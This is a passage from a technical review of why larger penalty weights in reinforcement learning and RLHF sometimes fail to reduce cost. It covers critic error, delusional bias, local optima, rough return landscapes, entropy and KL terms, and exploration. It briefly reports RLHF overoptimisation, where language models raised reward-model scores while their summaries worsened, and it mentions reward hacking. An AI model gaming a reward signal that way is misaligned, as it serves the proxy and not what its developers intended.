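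Errors can also accumulate over a long task. *Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) bounds the suboptimality gap ε for one method by a sum of terms, one of which measures how far critic error shifts the policy from the one an exact critic would give. If that shift stays constant throughout training, its contribution to the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. This worst-case bound does not rule out large reversals from small critic errors, but it also does not show that they are common.

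More training does not remove every error. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) first assumes that the critic can represent the true values exactly. When it drops this assumption, the analysis includes a minimum error that further fitting cannot reduce. This minimum probably depends on λ, because λ affects the values the critic has to represent. If a network can fit smooth task rewards well but not the sharp jump in cost at the edge of an obstacle, a larger λ gives more weight to the part it fits badly.

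Comparing two critics may not expose the problem, because their disagreement measures only how their errors differ and so misses any error they share (*CARE-VI*, 2026).

### How much do critic errors matter in practice?

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely when its return is higher than the critic's estimate, rather than picking the action with the highest estimated value. An inaccurate critic can therefore make worse actions more likely.

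Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, tested how much critic error matters on five simulated robot tasks. The simplest policy-gradient method normally updates the critic once per batch of data, and they increased the number of critic updates without changing the policy update. With 50 or more critic updates, the method matched PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and beat it on Ant and Humanoid. As the critic's error shrank, the return rose. This is good evidence that critic error causes suboptimality, although they used only five seeds per task.

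The study also tested reward scaling, which divides the rewards by a running measure of their spread. Scaling helped when the critic received 1 or 10 updates per batch but made no significant difference at 100. An undertrained critic therefore seems to perform poorly when rewards are large. A large λ can make the combined reward much larger, so the critic's error may grow with λ unless the critic also trains for longer. The study did not vary a penalty, so it does not establish this as a cause of reversals.

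### Delusional bias

Q-learning, a value-based method, can miss the best policy that its network can represent. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) named this problem delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. It arises when the training targets assume a combination of future actions that no single setting of the network's parameters can produce.

Their example has four states in a row and two actions, which we can call stop and continue. Stopping in state 1 gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4. Continuing from state 4 gives a reward of 2, and all other rewards are zero. An unrestricted agent would continue in every state and receive 2.

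The critic, however, estimates the value of continuing as 0.8θ in states 1 and 2 and as −θ in states 3 and 4, where θ is one of its two parameters. Its estimate for stopping in states 2 and 3 is always zero. The agent continues in state 2 only if θ is positive and in state 3 only if θ is negative, so it can never continue in both. The best policy it can represent is to stop in state 1 and continue if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

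Q-learning does not find this policy. When θ is negative, continuing looks valuable in state 3, so the target for continuing in state 2 is high. To fit that target, training raises θ, which lowers the estimate for continuing in states 3 and 4. In the worked case, where the agent acts at random half of the time, θ settles at about −0.235. The estimate in state 4 is then 0.235 for continuing and 0.279 for stopping. The agent stops in both places and earns only 0.3.

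Whether this happens depends on the rewards. *ConQUR* (2020), a follow-up paper on deep Q-learning, notes that the example holds for a range of rewards and discount factors. Since λ changes the rewards, it can move a task into or out of such a range.

Lu and colleagues also describe a "discounting paradox". In one of their examples, an agent trained with γ = 0 does better than an agent trained with γ = 1 when both are evaluated at γ = 1. By the earlier swap argument, every reversal in a weight sweep involves the same paradox, with λ in place of γ.

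One remedy is to record which action choices each estimated value assumes and to discard combinations that no parameter setting can produce. This procedure provably finds the best representable policy, so it would also satisfy the monotone prediction. Using a larger network does not fully solve the problem, because any network of finite capacity has some combinations of choices that it cannot produce. We cannot infer from this how often large networks run into those combinations in practice.

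### A reversal with an accurate critic

Errors in states that the agent rarely visits can do even more damage. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, studied a procedure that alternates between fitting the critic to the current policy, with more weight on states it visits often, and switching to the actions that the critic rates highest. They showed that the procedure can settle on the worst possible policy even when the critic can represent the best one and evaluate it without error. In other examples, it cycled forever, or its result depended on the starting policy.

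Their three main examples share a layout and differ only in the order of the rewards. From the start, the agent can go left through states B and D or right through C and E. The critic must give B and E the same value, and likewise C and D. This layout also produces a reversal when the rewards depend on λ.

| Path | Reward on leaving first state | Reward on leaving second state | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 | Cost |
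|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (B, then D) | 0.5 | −2λ | −1.5 | −5.5 | 2 |
| Right (C, then E) | 2 − λ | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the agent starts by taking each path half the time. At λ = 1, the true values of B and E are −1.5 and 3, so their shared estimate is the average, 0.75. The true values of C and D are 4 and −2, so their shared estimate is 1. C therefore looks better than B, and the agent goes right. The critic then fits the values on the right-hand path, 3 for E and 4 for C, and the agent stays there.

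At λ = 3, the corresponding averages are −1.25 for B and E and −2 for C and D. B now looks better, so the agent goes left. The critic then fits the left-hand path, where B is worth −5.5 and D is worth −6. Since C shares D's estimate, going right looks worse, so the agent never tries it again, and the cost has risen from 1 to 2.

Going right is better by 5.5 at λ = 1 and by 7.5 at λ = 3, so this reversal does not come from a near-tie. The final critic at λ = 3 is exactly right about every state the agent visits after its choice, so a researcher who checked it only against the agent's own experience would find no error in those states. Real networks share values between states less crudely, but Young and Sutton report that the same kind of failure can occur with neural networks.

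### Gradient ascent to the wrong optimum

Local optima can cause reversals even when the critic is accurate, because policy-gradient methods move in small steps and can get stuck before reaching a much better policy.

Imagine five policies along a line. Training starts at the middle one and moves to a neighbour whenever that improves the objective.

| Position | J_r | J_c | Objective at λ = 0 | Objective at λ = 1 |
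|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Left | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Right | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Far right | 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

At λ = 0, training moves left and the objective rises from 3 to 3.5 to 4. At λ = 1, it moves right and the objective rises from 0 to 0.5 to 5. Adding the penalty therefore raises the final cost from 2 to 4, even though the far-right policy is optimal at both values of λ.

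The penalty initially had its intended effect. A step to the right lowers task return by 0.5 and cost by 1, so it increases the penalized return when λ exceeds 0.5, and the first step at λ = 1 lowers the cost from 3 to 2. The reversal happens because that step leads to a region that the run at λ = 0 never reached. The run at λ = 0 is the one that failed, though its lower cost might make it look more successful on a plot of cost alone.

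The cost falls again once λ exceeds 3.25. Moving from the right-hand policy to the far-right one gains 6.5 of task return but adds 2 units of cost, so above that penalty training stops short of the far right. As λ rises, the learned cost therefore goes from 2 to 4 and back to 2, while the exact optimum has a cost of 4 up to λ = 2.5 and 2 after that. The result also depends on where training starts.

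Real networks have thousands of parameters or more, and training often stops at a point that is not even a local optimum. In *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space*, Zhang, Deb and Mueller (2025) mapped the returns of policies near the ones PPO visits within a training iteration, and often found better policies in regions PPO had not explored.

### Rough return landscapes

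Gradient ascent works best when a small change in the parameters causes a small change in return. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) showed that this condition can fail in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

The Lyapunov exponent ℓ measures how quickly a small difference in state grows. After t steps, the difference has grown by a factor of about e^(ℓt), while discounting has multiplied the weight of that step by γ^t. If ℓ is greater than −ln γ, the difference grows faster than discounting shrinks its effect. At γ = 0.9 this requires growth of more than about 11% per step, but at γ = 0.99 just over 1% is enough.

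Above the threshold, Wang, Herbert and Gao prove only that a small parameter change of size δ changes the return by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ/ℓ is less than 1. This is a weak limit. With α = 0.5 and a constant of 1, it allows a change of one millionth in the parameters to change the return by one thousandth. The return may then have no gradient for training to use.

Under this condition, the return can be rough but doesn't have to be. For instance, if the cost is the same in every state, the return is smooth however chaotic the system is. The paper also gives an example in which the return is as rough as the theorem allows.

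The experiments simulated a pendulum, a two-link swinging arm called an acrobot, and Hopper. For each task, the researchers drew random network parameters, estimated the gradient, and computed the return at many closely spaced points in that direction. They also measured how the variance of the return grew as they sampled parameters from a wider region. On a smooth landscape, the variance grows at least as fast as the square of the region's width.

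The pendulum, which is not chaotic, had a measured power of 1.98, close to the value of 2 expected for a smooth landscape. For the acrobot, the estimate of α at γ = 0.9 was about 0.43, which indicates a rough landscape. Hopper's return followed a nearly straight line at γ = 0.8, became uneven at 0.9 and was extremely jagged at 0.99.

These tests show roughness in standard tasks, but only around random, untrained networks. The plots also approximate the infinite sum of costs by its first 1,000 terms, so they cannot show that the roughness continues at ever finer scales. The tests did not vary a penalty coefficient either.

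There is also some evidence of roughness near trained policies. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work by Rahn and colleagues that found abrupt changes in return there. How abrupt they are may depend on the training method. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared PPO with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing random changes to it. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated parameter changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, though the figure depended on how the study defined tolerance.

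Randomness makes the problem less severe. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains that averaging over a policy's random actions smooths the landscape, which helps explain why policy gradients often find good solutions. But the same averaging can flatten a narrow peak around the best policy, so training may miss it. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, show that noise in the environment can also make expected returns vary smoothly with the starting state, even when individual trajectories diverge. Their guarantee does not cover chaotic systems that are fully deterministic and observable, as some simulators are. In some chaotic tasks, they found that critics improved the final return when they predicted the whole distribution of returns, not just the average.

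In a weight sweep, roughness means that two runs can end with almost the same parameters but very different returns. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured the effect of a single update on trained PPO policies in four simulated robot tasks. They applied updates based on different small batches of data and recorded the return after each one. The standard deviation of these returns ranged from 106 in Ant to 799 in Walker2D.

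Suppose a run at λ = 1 ends with an unlucky update that leaves its objective 800 below the optimum, while a run at λ = 1.21 is exactly optimal. The bound on reversals allows the cost to rise by up to 800/0.21, or about 3,800. Because the bound divides by the gap between λ values, the theorem would rule out almost no reversals in a finely spaced sweep.

Jabs and colleagues attribute the instability to critics that track returns poorly. In Walker2D, where the spread was widest, the correlation between the critic's values and the actual returns was only 0.20. But HalfCheetah had a wider spread than Ant or Hopper despite a higher correlation (0.74, compared with about 0.5), so the evidence from these four tasks is inconclusive. Penalising extreme outcomes in the critic's predictions cut the spread in Walker2D to 196 but raised it in HalfCheetah from 265 to 413.

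Critic error and roughness may reinforce each other. Wang, Zhang and Gao argue that when a small policy update can change the true value sharply, the critic needs more updates to track that value. In their formula, with both learning rates at 0.001 and the unknown constants set to 1, the critic needs one update per policy update when α = 1 and about 32 when α = 0.5.

### Large penalties and step size

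The gradient of the penalised objective is the gradient of J_r minus λ times the gradient of J_c. When λ is large, the length of this combined gradient grows roughly in proportion to λ. With a fixed learning rate, the steps grow too, and training can overshoot the optimum.

A one-parameter example shows how this causes a reversal. Let J_r = x and J_c = x²/2, so the optimum is x = 1/λ and its cost, 1/(2λ²), falls as λ rises. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1 replaces x by x + 0.1(1 − λx) at each step. At λ = 10, it reaches the optimum in one step, with a cost of 0.005. At λ = 25, each step overshoots and leaves x on the other side of the optimum, 1.5 times as far away as before. If x starts at 1, the cost after ten steps is about 1,500. Costs in a real task usually have an upper limit, so a run with steps this long would be more likely to jump between poor policies than to diverge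 like this.

Some methods therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ:

(J_r − λJ_c)/(1 + λ)

This leaves the best policy unchanged. The weights on the two gradients become 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1, so the combined gradient is never longer than the longer of the two. In the example, the distance from the optimum at λ = 25 shrinks by about 10% per step instead of growing by 50%.

The division also slows learning of the task. At λ = 99, the task gradient has only 1% of its original weight, so a run of fixed length may end before the agent has learned the task well. The division doesn't reduce noise either, because random errors in the cost gradient still count λ times as much as those in the task gradient.

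Many researchers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. Adam largely cancels the effect of a constant λ on step size, but it takes time to adjust when λ changes during training. Spoor and colleagues found that λ often oscillates in constrained problems. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this oscillation to a delay, which arises because the standard update responds to the accumulated excess cost. Without the division, the gradient's length oscillates with λ.

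Dividing by 1 + λ preserves the monotone prediction only if it applies to the whole objective. If a method divides the reward and cost but not the bonus for randomness, the bonus counts 1 + λ times as much relative to them, which can change the best policy.

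## What do entropy bonuses and KL penalties change?

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms reward an agent for acting partly at random, so that it keeps trying different actions. They measure randomness by entropy, which is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n actions are equally likely. The agent then maximises

J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) + αH(π)

where H(π) is the expected discounted sum of the policy's entropy in the states it visits. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus.

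### Cost still falls, but task return can rise

If α is the same at both penalties, J_r + αH replaces J_r in the original proof, so cost is still predicted to change monotonically with the penalty.

The substitution does change what the proof implies about the task return. As λ rises, J_r + αH cannot rise at an exact optimum, but J_r alone can. If π₁ and π₂ are exactly optimal at λ₁ < λ₂, the first optimality inequality rearranges to

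J_r(π₂) − J_r(π₁) ≤ α(H(π₁) − H(π₂)) − λ₁(J_c(π₁) − J_c(π₂)).

The task return can therefore rise by at most α times the fall in entropy. Since H cannot exceed ln n/(1 − γ), the rise is at most α ln n/(1 − γ), which a researcher can compute in advance. With seven actions, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 1.9 units of return.

This weakens one of the earlier tests for suboptimality. If a larger penalty gives a higher return and a lower cost, J_r + αH must now also be higher to prove that the run at the smaller penalty was suboptimal. The small rises in return that Spoor and colleagues saw in Push1 and Hopper would be compatible with exact optimisation if their agents had a large enough entropy bonus. To apply the test, a researcher has to record entropy along with return and cost.

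### A choice among seven actions

Suppose an agent makes a single decision with α = 1. A risky action has reward 2 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 1 and cost 0, and five bad actions each have reward 0 and cost 3.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the exact optimal policy for a single decision with an entropy bonus. For the reward r − λc, this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/α). The table compares it with the optimal policy without the bonus.

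| λ | Reward | Cost | Entropy | Reward + entropy | Reward, no bonus | Cost, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 1.56 | 2.72 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 2.59 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 2.35 | 1 or 2 (tie) | 0 or 1 (tie) |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 1.87 | 1 | 0 |

With the bonus, cost falls with each increase in λ, but reward first rises and then falls. At λ = 0, the agent chooses one of the five bad actions 33% of the time, because spreading probability over them adds entropy. These actions also have the highest costs, so raising λ to 1 cuts their combined probability to 4%. Almost all of the probability they lose goes to the safe action, which has a higher reward. Above λ = 1, a higher penalty mainly moves probability from the risky action to the safe one, and reward falls.

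The slopes follow from the formula for the probabilities. When λ rises slightly, the logarithm of an action's probability changes at the rate (E[c] − c)/α, so actions that cost less than average become more likely. Multiplying this rate by the action's probability and its cost, then summing over actions, gives the slope of expected cost. Using its reward instead gives the slope of expected reward:

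dE[c]/dλ = −Var(c)/α

dE[r]/dλ = −Cov(r, c)/α

Expected cost cannot rise as λ increases because a variance cannot be negative, but expected reward can rise or fall because a covariance can have either sign. At λ = 0, actions with higher costs tend to have lower rewards, so the covariance is −0.74 and expected reward initially rises at a rate of 0.74 per unit of λ. The covariance reaches zero near λ = 0.83, where expected reward peaks at 1.44. The slopes are generally less simple in longer tasks, but the general proof still guarantees that expected cost does not rise.

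### When the effective temperature changes

The proof requires α to stay fixed relative to the task reward. Many researchers instead use weights that sum to one, which gives the objective (1 − w)J_r − wJ_c + αH. Dividing by 1 − w does not change the optimal policy, and it gives

J_r − λJ_c + α(1 + λ)H, with λ = w/(1 − w).

The effective temperature is therefore α(1 + λ), which is ten times as high at w = 0.9 as at w = 0. Zhang and colleagues divide by 1 + λ, which has the same effect if they leave the entropy bonus undivided.

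This can cause a cost reversal even when every policy is exactly optimal. Suppose a good action has reward 3 and cost 0, a bad action has reward 0 and cost 1, and α = 1. At λ = 0, the good action's score is 3 higher, so the agent chooses the bad one with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%. At λ = 1, the difference in scores grows to 4, but the effective temperature doubles to 2, so the agent chooses the bad action with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%. Expected cost more than doubles because the larger penalty also makes the agent act more randomly.

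Adding the two optimality inequalities, with temperatures α₁ and α₂, shows how large such a reversal can be:

J_c(π₂) − J_c(π₁) ≤ (α₂ − α₁)(H(π₂) − H(π₁))/(λ₂ − λ₁)

Cost can rise only if effective temperature and entropy change in the same direction. In the example, entropy rises from 0.19 to 0.37, so cost can rise by at most about 0.17, and it actually rises by 0.07.

A changing temperature can also weaken the response without reversing it. In the seven-action example, weights that sum to one would reduce the cost only to 0.99 at λ = 2, compared with 0.28 at a fixed temperature. The cost would never fall below 0.69, however large the penalty.

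*The Policy Cliff* models training on several rewards this way, with weights that sum to one in each state and a separate entropy bonus. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also used weights that sum to one. If their PPO agents had a fixed entropy bonus, as many PPO agents do, exact optimisation would no longer guarantee a non-negative rank correlation for randomly drawn weights.

Reward scaling has a similar effect. If an algorithm divides the combined reward by its standard deviation σ, the effective temperature is ασ, and σ usually grows when λ is large. Researchers can avoid the problem by applying the same scaling to the entropy bonus. With weights that sum to one, this means replacing α with α(1 − w).

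### Requiring a minimum entropy

A designer can require a minimum entropy instead of rewarding entropy. The agent then maximises J_r − λJ_c over all policies that meet the minimum. This set of policies is the same at every λ, and the objective has no entropy term, so the original theorem applies in full. Neither the cost nor the task return can rise as λ increases.

In the seven-action example, a minimum entropy of 1 gives these results:

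| λ | Reward | Cost | Temperature that gives this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.13 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 0.57 | 1.9 |

The temperature more than triples, but this does not cause a reversal. Entropy stays at 1, so the bound above is zero however much the temperature changes.

Practical algorithms enforce such a constraint only approximately. Soft actor-critic, a popular method for controlling simulated robots, often adjusts α during training. It raises α when the policy's average entropy is below a target and lowers it when the average is above. This adjustment takes time, so a run can end with its entropy off target. If α₁ is 0.6 and the run at the higher penalty ends with 0.2 less entropy than the other, the task return could rise by up to 0.12 even if each policy is optimal for its final α.

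The algorithm also averages entropy over states from stored experience, much of it collected by older versions of the policy. Agents trained with different penalties visit different states, so the same entropy target can allow different policies in each run. This violates the theorem's condition that the set of available policies stay the same.

### Smooth changes can still go the wrong way

Without an entropy bonus, the optimal policy can jump from one action to another where they tie. *The Policy Cliff* proves that an entropy bonus removes these jumps. In any state, the share of probability that moves between actions is at most

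(largest change in reward)/(2α(1 − γ)).

In the seven-action example, raising λ from 1 to 1.1 changes each action's reward by at most 0.3. With α = 1 and γ = 0, at most 15% of the probability moves between actions. This bound is much weaker at typical training settings. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows a completely different policy after a reward change of only 0.0002.

Continuity limits how far the policy moves but doesn't determine whether its returns rise or fall. In the seven-action example, expected reward rises and then falls smoothly. In the two-action example, expected cost rises smoothly when the effective temperature doubles. Without an entropy bonus, the optimal policy in the seven-action example jumps from the risky action to the safe one at λ = 1, yet both reward and cost move in the predicted direction.

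However, an entropy bonus does limit the damage from small training errors. Çağatan and Akgün's derivation implies that, for a single decision, a policy's suboptimality gap ε equals α times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another by averaging, under the first distribution, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of actions therefore differ by at most √(ε/(2α)).

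For example, if two policies in the seven-action problem each have a gap of 0.01, each expected cost is within 0.21 of its optimum, because the costs span a range of 3. So no reversal can exceed 0.42, however close the two penalties are. The general bound would allow a reversal of 2 for penalties 0.01 apart.

### KL penalties in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write responses that score highly under a reward model trained on human preferences. To keep the language model from changing too much, developers usually subtract from this score β times the language model's KL divergence from a reference model, typically the same model before RLHF.

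The monotone prediction applies directly, with KL divergence as the penalized quantity and β as its coefficient. At exact optima, a larger β never raises the KL divergence or the reward-model score. This result covers only the score used in training, which may not match people's judgments of response quality.

At the exact optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(score/β). The derivative with respect to β is −Var(score)/β² for the expected score and −Var(score)/β³ for the KL divergence. The ratio of these derivatives is β, so a plot of expected score against KL divergence should rise steeply where β is large and flatten as β falls.

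In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) plotted this relationship for PPO and their own method, KLQ. They trained models with about one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to respond in conversations. For each task they varied the KL coefficient, then measured the score and KL divergence on held-out prompts at the end of training.

The smoothed curves did not rise steadily. Brown and colleagues attribute this to noise in training, and they lacked the computing power for many repeats. Smoothing is unlikely to have created the dips, because averaging neighbouring points on a steadily rising curve should give another rising curve.

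If a dip is real, the policy with the higher KL divergence and lower score is suboptimal for every β, by the argument used earlier for return and cost. But the theorem applies to the training prompts, and the comparison could change slightly on a different set.

KLQ's policy always has the exact softmax form for the values it estimates, so the policy can be suboptimal only if those estimates are wrong. KLQ's curves were still about as irregular as PPO's, so the right policy form was not enough to produce an orderly response.

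Training length may be part of the explanation. Each run had 75,000 episodes, and the default coefficient β was 0.05. With that β, if one response scores 1 point higher than another, the exact optimum multiplies the odds in its favour by e²⁰, or about 500 million. A run this short is unlikely to get close to that optimum, so the final policy may depend more on the learning rate and the number of steps than on β.

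In PPO, the KL coefficient β also has no effect at the start, because the model begins as a copy of the reference model, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Runs with different coefficients therefore start out in the same direction, apart from random variation. If β is small, the runs may stay close for much of training, and noise can then easily put their final results in the wrong order.

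If KL divergence rose by 1 when β increased from 0.05 to 0.1, the earlier bound would require the two runs to fall short of their maximum penalised scores by a combined total of only 0.05 points.

### Entropy bonuses in language-model training

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and tried six values of α from 0.01 to 0.5. They used RLOO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt and does not require a critic.

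In this sweep, a larger α should never lower the entropy bonus per unit of α or raise the reward-model score. Çağatan and Akgün divided the bonus by response length because a model could otherwise increase its bonus by writing longer text. The theorem still holds for the length-adjusted bonus, but it does not guarantee that total entropy rises.

The results depended much more on the learning rate than on α. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 1B and 6.9B models overoptimised at every α: their summaries got worse as training optimised the reward-model score. At 10⁻⁷, both trained stably, and the 1B model did about as well without an entropy bonus as with one. The 2.8B model overoptimised at all six values of α, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

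An exact optimum does not depend on the learning rate, so at least some of these runs were far from optimal. In the 1B and 6.9B models, the KL divergence from the reference model grew roughly linearly, which also suggests that they were far from optimal. Their policies were still changing, and we can infer little from the theorem about the order of policies at that stage.

Çağatan and Akgün also found that the entropy bonus tended to rise during runs that overoptimised and fall during stable ones. They argue that a KL penalty pulls the model back when it drifts from the reference, while an entropy bonus does not. Their explanation is plausible, but the association does not violate the monotone prediction, which compares the final policies at different values of α.

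Pythia models choose from about 50,000 tokens, so the entropy per token cannot exceed about 10.8, and at α = 0.5 the bonus can reach about 5.4. A bonus of that size is large next to the reward-model scores, which Çağatan and Akgün scaled by their running standard deviation, so even an exact optimiser might accept some nonsensical text. The many possible nonsensical responses would play the same role as the five bad actions. But the 2.8B model still failed at α = 0.01, where the bonus can add at most 0.11, so the direct incentive to be random cannot be the whole explanation.

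The scaling also makes similar values of α hard to compare. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 in the run with α = 0.2 and 1.0 in the run with α = 0.3, the effective temperatures are 0.32 and 0.30, so the run with the lower α has the higher effective temperature.

Çağatan and Akgün also penalised entropy instead of rewarding it, extending the sweep to negative α. The monotone prediction still applies, so an exact optimiser's reward-model score should be highest at α = 0. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 stopped the 1B model from overoptimising, while penalties of 0.2 or more stalled its progress. No penalty gave a stable improvement for the 2.8B model. The 1B result suggests that the sign of the entropy term mattered, because the rest of the training setup was unchanged.

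Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed. The 2.8B model failed at every α and both learning rates, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the order of results at neighbouring values of α could easily be seed noise.

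## How does incomplete exploration distort the response?

Critic errors and local optima can cause reversals even when an agent has plenty of data about every option, but often it does not. In most reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own experience, so it learns about an outcome only if its behaviour leads there. The reward weights shape that behaviour from early in training, so they also affect which policies the agent can discover.

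Let Π(λ) be the set of policies that a run with penalty coefficient λ discovers. Even if training always picks the best policy in this set, the monotone prediction can fail, because it requires the set to be the same at both coefficients. Suppose a higher penalty shrinks the set, so that the run at λ₁ discovers every policy that the run at λ₂ does. The first inequality in the proof still holds, but the second can fail because the run at λ₂ may never discover the policy learned at λ₁. If cost rises for this reason, the policy learned at λ₂ must be suboptimal for that penalty.

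### A safe route that some runs never find

Suppose that in every run the agent has already found a hazardous route with a task return of 10 and a cost of 5. A safe route has a return of 9 and a cost of 0, but the agent still has to discover it. The safe route is better whenever λ exceeds 0.2. It scores 9 at any λ, while the hazardous route scores 7.5 at λ = 0.5 and 5 at λ = 1.

Suppose 80% of runs find the safe route at λ = 0.5 but only 30% find it at λ = 1, because the larger penalty lowers the reward from exploratory detours. Each run follows the best route it has found. Mean cost then rises from 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 at the lower penalty to 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 at the higher one, and mean task return rises from 9.2 to 9.7. Under exact optimisation, neither could rise when the penalty increases.

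The discovery rate can fall this much without an extreme change in behaviour. Suppose most detours end badly, so the agent estimates that a detour costs 3 units more than the known route. If the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated value, raising λ by 0.5 multiplies its chance of trying a detour by about e^(−1.5), or 0.22. If the chance of finding the safe route in each episode falls by the same factor, from 1.6% to 0.36%, the chance of finding it within 100 episodes falls from 80% to 30%.

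Poor exploration does not reverse the average response if it is equally poor at every weight. If 80% of runs found the safe route at both weights, the mean cost would be 1.0 at both. But a researcher who trained only one run per weight would see a reversal 16% of the time, when the run at λ = 0.5 finds the safe route and the run at λ = 1 does not. If the discovery rate were 80% at λ = 0.5 and 30% at λ = 1, the researcher would see a reversal 56% of the time.

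### A small penalty that stopped all progress

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) directly measured how a penalty affects exploration. In their MysteryPath task, an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path that changes every episode. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so the agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

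Without a penalty for falling, agents with five types of memory network reached the goal in 14% to 20% of episodes. With a penalty of 1/128 per fall, all five scored 0%. They stopped falling, but they stayed on known safe squares until time ran out. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no experience of its reward to learn from.

Even an ideal agent cannot learn a new path without risking some falls, so Malegaonkar and colleagues are not quite right that the penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. But giving up was still clearly suboptimal for most of the networks. One agent that also received a bonus for visiting new places ended with a success rate of 66% and 6.7 falls per episode. Even if every success came on the last step, that behaviour would earn a discounted return of about 0.29 after subtracting the penalty, compared with 0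 for giving up. Giving up may have been close to optimal for a sixth network, which had no memory and reached the goal only 6% of the time without the penalty.

Falls dropped to zero as predicted, so the penalty did not cause a cost reversal. The exploration failure shows up only in the task return.

Two exploration bonuses restored learning, and agents that received either one reached the goal within the first several thousand steps. One bonus was 2.6 times the penalty and the other only 0.3 times, so Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses did not work by outweighing the penalty. But these figures appear to be averages, and the smaller bonus is given only on first visits, so it may still have exceeded the penalty when it was given.

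A small positive reward also suppressed exploration. When agents earned 0.1/128 for each return to a familiar square, the five memory networks' success rates fell to between 2% and 7%. An agent could earn at most about 0.16 this way, far less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

In a second task, MemoryS13, an agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at a junction. A penalty of 1/845 per move caused no collapse there. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty-free place to stop, but their description of the task includes an action with no penalty. More likely, agents encounter the reward early whether or not they have learned the task, because a guess at the junction is right half the time.

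### Two reasons to enter a pit

An agent that settles for a poor outcome may not have explored enough, or the outcome may be optimal under the reward as written. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows both cases in one small grid. The agent can reach a goal worth 10 in eight steps or a pit in four. Each step before the last gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The pit's default penalty is 10, but students can change it.

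From the start state, going to the goal is worth 6.38 and going to the pit is worth 0.857R − 0.285, where R is the pit reward. The pit therefore becomes optimal when R exceeds 7.774. Jueng trained Q-learning agents for 600 episodes with pit rewards on either side of this threshold, using 10 seeds each.

| Pit reward | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Optimal choice | Learned choice |
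|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit in all 10 runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit in all 10 runs |

At +5, the agents explored too little. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so the agents kept collecting its reward before they could find the goal, and every training episode ended in a pit. At +20, the agents were right to enter the pit given their reward, and the error was in the reward's design. More exploration could correct the policy at +5, but at +20 it would only confirm that entering the pit is best. Jueng reports having first mistaken the +5 result for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward.

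The learned response is flat between rewards of +5 and +20, so this is not a reversal either. An exact optimiser would go from never entering the pit at +5 to always entering it at +20, but poor exploration made the agents switch to the pit at too low a reward.

Q-learning can learn from any behaviour, including behaviour that ignores the rewards. In a separate test with the normal rewards, Jueng's agents moved completely at random during training, so the reward weights did not affect which experiences they collected. They still learned the optimal route, though more slowly. Jueng does not report this test for a pit reward of +5.

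### When doing nothing is optimal

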